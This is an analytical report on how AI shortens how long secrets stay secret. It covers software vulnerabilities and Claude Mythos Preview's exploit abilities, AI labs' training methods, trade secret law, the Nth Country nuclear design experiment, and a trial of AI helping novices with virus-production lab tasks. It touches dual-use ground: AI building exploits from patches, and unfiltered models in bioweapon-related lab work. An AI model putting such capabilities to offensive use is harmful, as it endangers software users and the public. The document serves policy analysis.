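Maintainers began to receive multiple valid reports of the same flaws. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. He added that the invalid reports were each wrong in a different way. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, described independent groups using AI to find the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the period when maintainers keep a reported flaw private.

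Linux has changed its rules in response (Slashdot, *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*). Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, wrote that anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as already public, because several researchers regularly find the same bug at once, "often on the same day". The reporter should still withhold the code that triggers the bug.

The search for software flaws looks a lot like the unclonable encryption case, since everyone asks a model to find flaws in the same published code. If many people try a new model in the week it comes out, several of them could find the same flaw on the same day, even if nobody had found it in the previous ten years.

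It is harder to say how much the rate of rediscovery has risen. Bagnall's estimate of a third is well above the 12.7% in the older records, but it was an impression, not a count, and it included bugs of every severity. Before AI, more than a quarter of Bugcrowd's less severe flaws already had duplicates. Handling reports in private also takes more work, which gives maintainers another reason to give up on secrecy. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects, admitted that the volume of reports was part of why he was tempted to abandon embargoes.

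In another message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), someone from the company ROI AI wrote that they had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. They also argued that duplicates are useful because they show maintainers what to fix first. Bagnall's remark about invalid reports supports this, because if false alarms rarely match, two matching reports are a good sign that a flaw is real and that others can find it.

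### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software first. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach "differential access".

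Anthropic was withholding a model that can find software flaws. This keeps many undiscovered flaws secret at once, but only until someone else has a model as good.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

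If the other laboratories kept to the earlier trend, their best models would have caught up with Mythos Preview by about November, seven months after April, so Glasswing's members had perhaps half a year to find and fix the flaws it could exploit.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But they were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it.

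Curl's maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw.

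Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages there were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. This still affects how long flaws stay secret, because a thousand suspected flaws are of no use to a seeker until someone works out which are real. A model that can build a working exploit can do that checking itself. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two of the companies that used Mythos Preview, said it could also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Holders may therefore need to reconsider flaws they dismissed as too minor to matter.

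### From a patch to a working attack

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what the maintainers changed and work out what was wrong. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then at risk, so the time it takes to build an exploit matters as much as the time it takes to find a flaw.

BUSBY's records show that, before AI, its skilled developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a reliable exploit. They finished almost a third of the exploits within a week and 71% within a month, but one took 955 days. These times run from the discovery of the flaw, not the release of a patch, and include pauses, since developers sometimes put an exploit aside for months.

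Many of the tests in Epoch's index give a model a description of a known flaw and ask it to build an exploit, which is roughly an attacker's position after reading a patch or a security announcement. The index is therefore better evidence about the time from patch to attack, where Mythos Preview's gain was clearest, than about the time a flaw stays hidden. Anthropic also found that the model could often take control of a program when told very little about the flaw, which earlier models could rarely do. But the index measures how often a model succeeds, not how many days it saves a real attacker. Bagnall, who has seen the same change from the maintainers' side, thinks AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch, and that it is now more important for everyone to patch at the same time.

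### Disclosure deadlines

People who report flaws privately usually set a deadline, after which they publish. Under its *90+30 policy*, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. A flaw patched on day 47 therefore becomes public on day 77.

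The 90-day period makes sense if others probably won't find the flaw first, and the 30-day period makes sense if attackers gain a lot from the published details. AI makes both conditions less likely to hold. An attacker with a good enough model can start from the patch without waiting for the details.

Project Zero has nevertheless kept its deadlines. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The team made one change before the flood of AI reports. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publicly names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Big Sleep, a Google project that uses AI to find flaws, joined the trial. These notices give no technical details, but seekers can learn from them that the product has a flaw to find. This probably adds little for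 a product that hundreds of people are already searching.

Linux has a much shorter timetable. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* lets maintainers hold back a finished patch for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The new rule on AI removes most of the private stage before that delay. Stanley's projects still allow up to 90 days, but he described their procedures as "bursting at the seams".

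### Hoarded flaws and reported flaws

Faster rediscovery hurts both people who hoard flaws and people who are trying to get them fixed. If AI made rediscovery five times as fast, a figure chosen only for illustration, BUSBY's average of 6.9 years would fall to about 1.4. A government that counted on a zero-day lasting for years would have to replace it much more often, and would have a weaker case for leaving its own citizens exposed in the meantime.

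Before AI, once somebody had privately reported a flaw, the chance that another person would report it within 90 days was about 10% for Chrome and 20% for Android. If AI made the search for flaws five times as fast, and all flaws were equally hard to find, those chances would rise to about 39% and 68%. Maintainers would then have to release a patch within 18 days to bring the risk back to where it was.

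AI can help write patches. In the mailing-list discussion, Lucas Holt asked people who report flaws with AI to have it write a possible patch as well. But someone still has to test the patch and install it on every machine. Bagnall notes that some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning upgrades to one large system, while their own computers update smaller programs automatically. Unless AI shortens these upgrades too, the owners of large systems will be exposed for longer than they are now.

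Over several years, how long flaws stay secret also depends on how many there are. Security experts have argued about this since well before AI. Ablon and Bogart cite Bruce Schneier's view that flaws are plentiful and Dan Geer's that they are scarce enough for the US government to buy them all. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one does little good because an attacker can find another, but if they are scarce, a fast search could remove most of them and leave few for hoarders to find. The curl result is some evidence for scarcity, at least in a small and heavily checked program that several AI tools had already searched. But programmers keep writing new code, which can bring new flaws.

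### Are other secrets like software flaws?

Software flaws are among the easiest secrets to rediscover. Anyone looking for a flaw can download the software that contains it and search with computers, without a laboratory. A test can show within minutes whether a suspected flaw is real. Bug bounties also give people a financial reason to look.

Weaknesses in public ciphers share most of these features, although checking an attack on a full-strength cipher can take far more computing. A secret recipe or manufacturing process shares few of them, because the product may not show how it was made and each guess may need a slow, expensive experiment. The duplicate reports of 2026 are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much AI speeds up rediscovery than to a typical case.

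Unlike many dangerous techniques, a software flaw can be patched. Once everyone has installed the patch, the flaw is harmless and its finder can publish everything. But keeping one flaw secret may not stop an attacker, who can break into a network with any flaw that works. Someone who needs a particular formula has fewer alternatives, so withholding it can protect people for longer.

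## How long do AI laboratories' methods stay secret?

AI companies' methods are more like secret recipes than software flaws, because using a finished model reveals little about how the developer made it. This is true even of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Large language models learn mostly in two stages, and companies keep secrets about both. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

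| Kind of secret | Example | How a rival could find it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | A new way to reward good reasoning | Try ideas from papers, or infer it from what the model can do | Some methods only pay off in large models |
| Data mixture | How much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to use | Train many small models on different mixtures | The best mixture for a small model may not suit a large one |
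| Settings | How strongly to adjust the model at each step | Automated search | Every full-size trial is expensive |
| Negative result | A promising approach that failed | Try it and fail too | A failure may only mean that the trial was badly run |

Settings are probably the easiest of these for an AI agent to find, since it can search for them by computation and score the results. Nobody sets out to find a negative result, so a rival learns it by spending money on the same mistake. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks wouldn't produce massive gains.

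The size of large companies' experiments also gives their secrets some protection. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A rival that tested it in a small run would see a 10% gain and might move on, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped ideas after poor results on small datasets. If the rival had heard that a leading company used the design, it would have a reason to keep testing it.

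### How much the methods are worth

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the value of companies' methods from the value of their computers. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They calculated the computing power behind each model from its size and the amount of text it learned from. Their regression then splits the score into parts:

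ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(c) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and c is the number of operations used in training. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, and the company term captures an advantage common to one company's models. The remainder is specific to each model. Dividing a term by 0.79 converts it into factors of ten in computing power, so a company with a term of 0.79 gets the score an ordinary small developer would get with ten times as many operations.

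Computing power explained 32% of the differences among all the models and 45% among those from major developers. Company advantages explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explained 3–10%. Much of the rest was specific to individual models. After allowing for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile used computing power 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that spread comes from models built for special purposes, but it also suggests that companies don't have a method that reliably produces efficient models.

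Computing power contributed far more than secrets to the improvement in the best models. The best model from the first year of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best from the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with about 5,000 times the computing power. In the regression's units, the gain was 2.5. Computing power added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantage only 0.3. These were partly offset by a loss of 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient compared with other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B was compared with other Meta models.

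Secrets mattered more in small models. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and company advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to the fall.

These estimates are least certain for the companies with the most secrets to protect. OpenAI's estimated company-specific advantage is tenfold, but the margin of error runs from no advantage to several hundredfold, and the estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise. These companies don't publish their training figures, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates.

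Those estimates of computing power may be too high, which would make the advantage from secret methods look smaller than it was. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders also overestimated OpenAI's computing power, and did so by a factor of ten, its advantage in methods was roughly ten times larger than the regression shows.

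Kaplan also thinks better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took 40 times that number. Both accounts could be right about their own period, since Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which improve by working through a problem at length before they answer. If so, methods have become more valuable since March 2025.

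### Are the secrets decisive?

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected that the leading American companies' unpublished methods would soon be as valuable as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He thought stealing them was the likeliest way for China to keep up.

Shlegeris disagrees. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which he wrote with a colleague, he estimates that he would have to see about 2.5 months into the future to learn as much as an employee of a leading company knows now. That is close to the median guess of the company staff he asked. He doesn't think the companies' secret methods give them much of an advantage, because open-weight models aren't far behind even though their developers have less computing power and worse data.

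Shlegeris was asking what would help him make AI safer, and many valuable training tricks wouldn't, so his 2.5 months isn't an estimate of how long a method stays secret. He also hears a lot of gossip through his unusually good connections, so someone outside the field would be further behind. He does list some secrets that mattered. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text before Google DeepMind published the answer, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws.

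Converting an advantage in methods into time is one way to compare the two views. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing power between their first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. At that pace, a follower would need a little under two years to make up a tenfold advantage and nearly four years to make up a hundredfold one, both much longer than the observed lag.

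Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, the company said V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. DeepSeek was judging its own product, but the best open-weight models were still only some months behind in December. They lag further behind the models that leading companies keep for internal use.

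A short lag in performance can hide a longer lag in methods. Shlegeris notes that open-weight developers probably trained their models heavily on the outputs of stronger ones, so the gap in performance understates the gap in methods. One person who replied to his essay thought open-weight models look better on tests than they are, partly because test questions get into their training data. Another believed that companies had kept many trade secrets from the public and couldn't reconcile this with the short lag, unless copying helped more than Shlegeris implied or the secrets mattered less.

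So the short lag is good evidence that followers soon reach roughly the same performance even when methods are secret, but much weaker evidence that they know those methods.

### From o1 to R1

The best-known recent case is the method behind OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Shlegeris dates the work, under the name Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI kept the work secret for at least ten months before releasing a preview of o1 in September 2024.

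In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its o1 model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but the company hid the raw reasoning from users and did not publish the method. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. On the same day, another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a similar approach for its Kimi k1.5.

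DeepSeek's method was simple. The model tries problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek also disclosed its failed attempts, including one with a more elaborate technique that searches through many possible steps, which saved other developers some expensive experiments.

The secret lasted about fourteen months, counting from November 2023, and only the last four came after o1's release. As with public-key encryption, outsiders moved quickly once they knew that something worked. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method. James Ellis had made the opposite mistake about Diffie and Hellman.

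OpenAI alleged soon afterwards that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so this isn't a clear case of independent rediscovery. But users couldn't see o1's raw reasoning, and DeepSeek had also trained a version of its model by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples. So DeepSeek probably had a working method of its own, even if it also copied from OpenAI.

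Human researchers did nearly all this work, so the four months are a useful baseline for how quickly a well-funded rival could follow before AI agents did much research.

### What automation gives the followers

A follower with fewer chips than the leader has to choose its experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models do this on eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resistant to manipulation. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, so that the tested model's programming skill doesn't decide the result.

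Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours and had to finish within 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If that expert took 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before that.

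The quality of the final result improved much more slowly, doubling about every fifteen months with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models can match an expert's result is therefore improving faster than their ability to surpass it. That favours followers, who mainly need to match what others have already achieved.

But TasteVal is easier than real research because every task has a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The best humans first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated one.

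Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the published literature and sort them by how new their approach was. Most followed a known recipe or combined known components. Some changed a component, but none contained a structurally new one, and neither did about 1,600 more experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either; only 8% of their submissions changed a component, and the rest used published parts unchanged. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention.

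Current systems are therefore best at finding secret methods that combine published parts or depend on well-chosen settings. Methods that need a new component are harder for them to find, which fits the fact that the models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people published in 2026 in four areas of computing. The agents fell well short of the human researchers' judgement. They were better at identifying the directions a field was taking than the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. In AI, rivals usually already know the direction, such as improving reasoning, and the concrete approach is the secret. The test may miss other routes to the same result, though, because a proposal that resembles no published paper might still work.

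### What automation gives the leaders

Leading companies use the same kinds of agent, often with stronger models and far more chips. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes the company's progress from the inside. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

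METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. AI systems could not yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below half. His argument is that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that some of the credit belongs to the extra chips. He uses a simple model of progress:

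progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Chips limit how much followers can gain from AI agents. Under the formula, a company whose agents multiply its research labour by ten progresses about 3.5 times as fast if it has no more chips, and ten times as fast if it also gets ten times the chips. These figures depend on exponents that one modeller chose, but Kaplan agrees on the general point, calling computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An advantage in computing power can therefore protect a secret even when a rival's agents are as good as the holder's.

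Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its estimate, so readers can't check it. The company had the right to redact non-public information, and said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, especially regretted losing the analysis of bottlenecks, because it bears on whether progress will speed up further.

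None of these is a training method, so the redactions suggest that Anthropic also thinks it risky to let rivals know how its research is going. A rival that learned what was slowing Anthropic down could look for the same obstacle in its own work. If it learned that a line of research had produced a measured gain, it would also know that the line was worth pursuing, much as OpenAI did from the rumour about the Millennium problems. Only Anthropic and METR have seen the redacted material, so we can't tell how much it would have helped a rival.

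AI companies do publish some measures of their progress. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict text. He suggested that companies might agree not to pass certain levels until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in reply, a month after METR's redacted report came out. Rivals can learn from the curve what level of pretraining is possible, but not how to reach it. The curve also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning.

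### A lead made of short-lived secrets

Faster rediscovery and faster discovery can happen together. If a company finds new methods at a steady rate, the number it holds that rivals don't have is:

methods still secret = methods found per year × average shelf life in years

Suppose a leading company finds 12 useful methods a year and each stays secret for a year on average. At any time, it has 12 methods that its rivals lack. If automation doubles its rate of discovery and halves the time each method stays secret, it still has 12. If its rate of discovery doubles but methods stay secret for only three months, it has 6. If much better agents let the company find 48 methods a year and each stays secret for six months, it has 24.

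A company can therefore extend its lead even as each of its secrets lasts less time. New discoveries don't help a holder who wants to keep one particular dangerous method from everyone else, because they don't make a leaked method secret again.

It is unclear which way the balance has moved in 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than the field. METR offers less dramatic explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag does not suggest that followers have fallen far behind.

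### Copying and hiring

A rival may be able to gain much of the benefit of a secret method without rediscovering it. It can use distillation, which means sending a leading model a large number of questions, collecting the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. The method stays secret but gives its developer less of an advantage.

Distillation is often better value for a follower. The leading company has already spent the money on data, experiments and failures, and the follower buys answers from the finished model. The leader can hide its model's raw reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or block suspicious customers, but it can't hide the answers from the people who buy them. Distillation helps a follower stay close behind the leader, but the follower still has to wait for a release, and a model that only imitates another will struggle to overtake it.

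Hiring a rival's staff spreads the methods themselves. A researcher who changes companies knows which approaches worked and which failed, and has much of the tacit knowledge a paper would leave out. An agent that rediscovered a method would still have to get it working, which Epoch AI's models struggled to do.

Employees also share information without changing jobs. Shlegeris writes that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often gets the best gossip about one company from friends at another. Researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important proprietary information. He guesses that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, even though companies limit which secrets each employee can see. One person who replied to his essay had the impression that far more information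 passes between the leading companies than from them to open-weight developers.

If that is right, how long a secret lasts depends on who is seeking it. Leaks may reveal it to another leading company within months, so faster rediscovery makes little difference, as in the earlier example of a secret that was already leaking quickly. Rediscovery matters more for a small developer or a distant government without such contacts, though they also tend to have fewer chips.

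Nobody has published a rate for copying or hiring that could go into the model. The evidence that they matter consists of gossip, accusations, and the fact that followers stay close to leaders despite having weaker resources. Their importance is still plausible, because both are cheaper than repeating years of experiments.

### What trade secret law protects

Trade secret law forbids theft but, under *Kewanee*, allows independent discovery. Sprankling adds in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* that the independent discoverer in effect becomes a co-owner of the secret. Both companies can then keep it from everyone else.

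A secret also has to qualify for protection. Under the federal statute and the nearly identical one that almost all US states have adopted, the information must have economic value, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The information must not be generally known to the people who could profit from it, or "readily ascertainable" by proper means, which roughly means easy to find out honestly.

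Neither statute defines that phrase. Most courts ask how much time, effort and expense it would take to acquire or reproduce the information. One court protected a list of likely fireworks buyers partly because compiling it had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential legal summary, the law also protects a secret that someone could in theory piece together from scattered publications, because doing so would take a person so much work.

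Sprankling points out that these standards assume a human searcher. An AI system can read the scattered publications quickly, and it might compile the list of fireworks buyers without phoning anyone. If courts start considering what AI can find, information that used to qualify could lose protection even though nobody has found it yet. Sprankling predicts this change, but it is not settled law. He also thinks it is unclear whether using AI to obtain an existing secret counts as "improper means".

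Proving such a case would be difficult. A company that sues over a secret has to show that others couldn't easily have found it, usually by showing how much the discovery cost. If the company's own AI found the method cheaply, the low cost would weaken its case. Sprankling suggests that the company might have to show that no public system would produce the same information from a similar prompt. It could point out that its own system isn't available to others, or that its prompt was unusually long and complicated.

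A court might therefore weigh something like a blind rediscovery test, which would have the same problems of leading questions and contamination. On the evidence so far, the results would depend heavily on the kind of secret. A company could cite Epoch AI's failed attempts to argue that a new training method is still hard to find, but it would have more trouble defending a combination of known techniques that an agent can find in five days for $282.

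## What changes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons science?

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, but someone who wants a weapon needs much more than the idea behind it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for nuclear weapons besides the will to have them: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and sites to build and test a device. AI could do some of the specialists' work and many of the calculations, but it can't supply uranium or a processing plant.

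Rediscovering a secret idea sooner therefore matters only to the extent that not knowing it was the obstacle to building a weapon. In the 1960s the US government ran an experiment to find out how much of an obstacle this was for nuclear weapons.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts were asking which would be next, a question they called the Nth country problem. That spring Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, asked two physicists who had just finished their PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" without using any secrets. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the records the government has released.

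The experiment was a blind test of whether people could rediscover secret information. The physicists could read anything in the open literature, and Livermore gave them unclassified help with computing and other technical work. They could communicate only in writing with the committee that supervised them. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression might otherwise have given something away.

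Livermore expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years. Livermore concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. A State Department official told colleagues that the two physicists had produced a workable design.

Outsiders can't check this, because the Department of Energy has censored the design and most of the evaluation. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The historian Alex Wellerstein is sceptical, and in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) he points to the surviving fragments of Livermore's critique. Livermore's reviewers used computer codes the physicists didn't have, and wrote that their calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures. They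 thought confidence in the expected force of the explosion was unwarranted.

Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon is being confident that it will work. American and Soviet designers got their confidence from thousands of test explosions. Dobson and Selden believed their own design needed no test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test.

The physicists weren't typical either. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also came across what they suspected were security leaks, the human equivalent of contamination, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. Unlike the scientists who built the first bomb at Los Alamos during the Second World War, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research on the physics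 involved.

Even if the design was as good as Frank said, it was a small part of the job. According to a Livermore appendix on costs, the major expense would be producing plutonium. The plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. Those people would work more hours in a week than the physicists had spent on the whole design. A reactor and processing plants would also be hard to hide.

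Control of material therefore mattered more than secrecy even in 1967. An AI system might cut three years of design work to months, but a country would still need years to build and run the plants. Secrecy about design matters more against someone who has stolen the material and can skip those years. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden said that a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could develop a nuclear weapon.

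### Skill that nobody has written down

After the war, many people believed that another country could learn the secret of the atomic bomb from a few pieces of paper. Frank told officials that most technical people would think understanding much harder to pass on. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this argument in 1995. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, and tacit knowledge.

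Their main example was Los Alamos. Writing in The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

If designers learn their judgement from colleagues and from tests, a country that stops testing and lets its designers retire will gradually lose some of that judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented in this sense. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

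History gives the argument some support. Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about the American bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own until 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, didn't test one until 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, though, so missing skills can't explain the whole delay.

Biological weapons are a better test of the argument, because material is less of an obstacle. The political scientist Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past weapons programmes and argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that a programme can still fail after gathering the necessary information and expertise. For her book of the same name, she interviewed scientists from the American and Soviet programmes and concluded that the greatest barrier is a lack of specialised knowledge, because living organisms are sensitive to handling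 and behave unpredictably.

An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs applies this argument to instructions written by AI. Even the most detailed protocol contains only what its writers could put into words. The article cites the Soviet anthrax and smallpox weapons as cases in which people could not use written information effectively without the matching tacit knowledge. According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't think AI removes this barrier, because new tools create problems that people need new expertise to solve.

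Scientists at SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological disasters, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary greatly in difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years. They note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 alone, so a great many people have the basic skills.

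Those graduates had teachers and equipped laboratories, so they are a poor guide to how fast someone could learn alone. But the two sides disagree mainly about which skills an attacker would need. Jia and colleagues think basic skills could be enough, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied large state programmes with ambitious aims that required much more than basic skills. Nobody can settle the question in public without describing how to do harm.

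AI could weaken the barrier by teaching people or by automating manual work. Jia and colleagues point out that some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, and a good AI tutor might supply it on request. Text helps much less with skills that depend on touch and practice, but a robot might make those skills unnecessary. Researchers have now tested both possibilities.

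### Can AI teach laboratory work?

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. That summer, the non-profit Active Site tested in a controlled trial whether such models could help beginners with lab work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus, and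 were given no protocols or technical help. Success meant completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Success at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

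For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). On average, they forecast that AI would more than double the success rate, but four people succeeded with AI and five without it.

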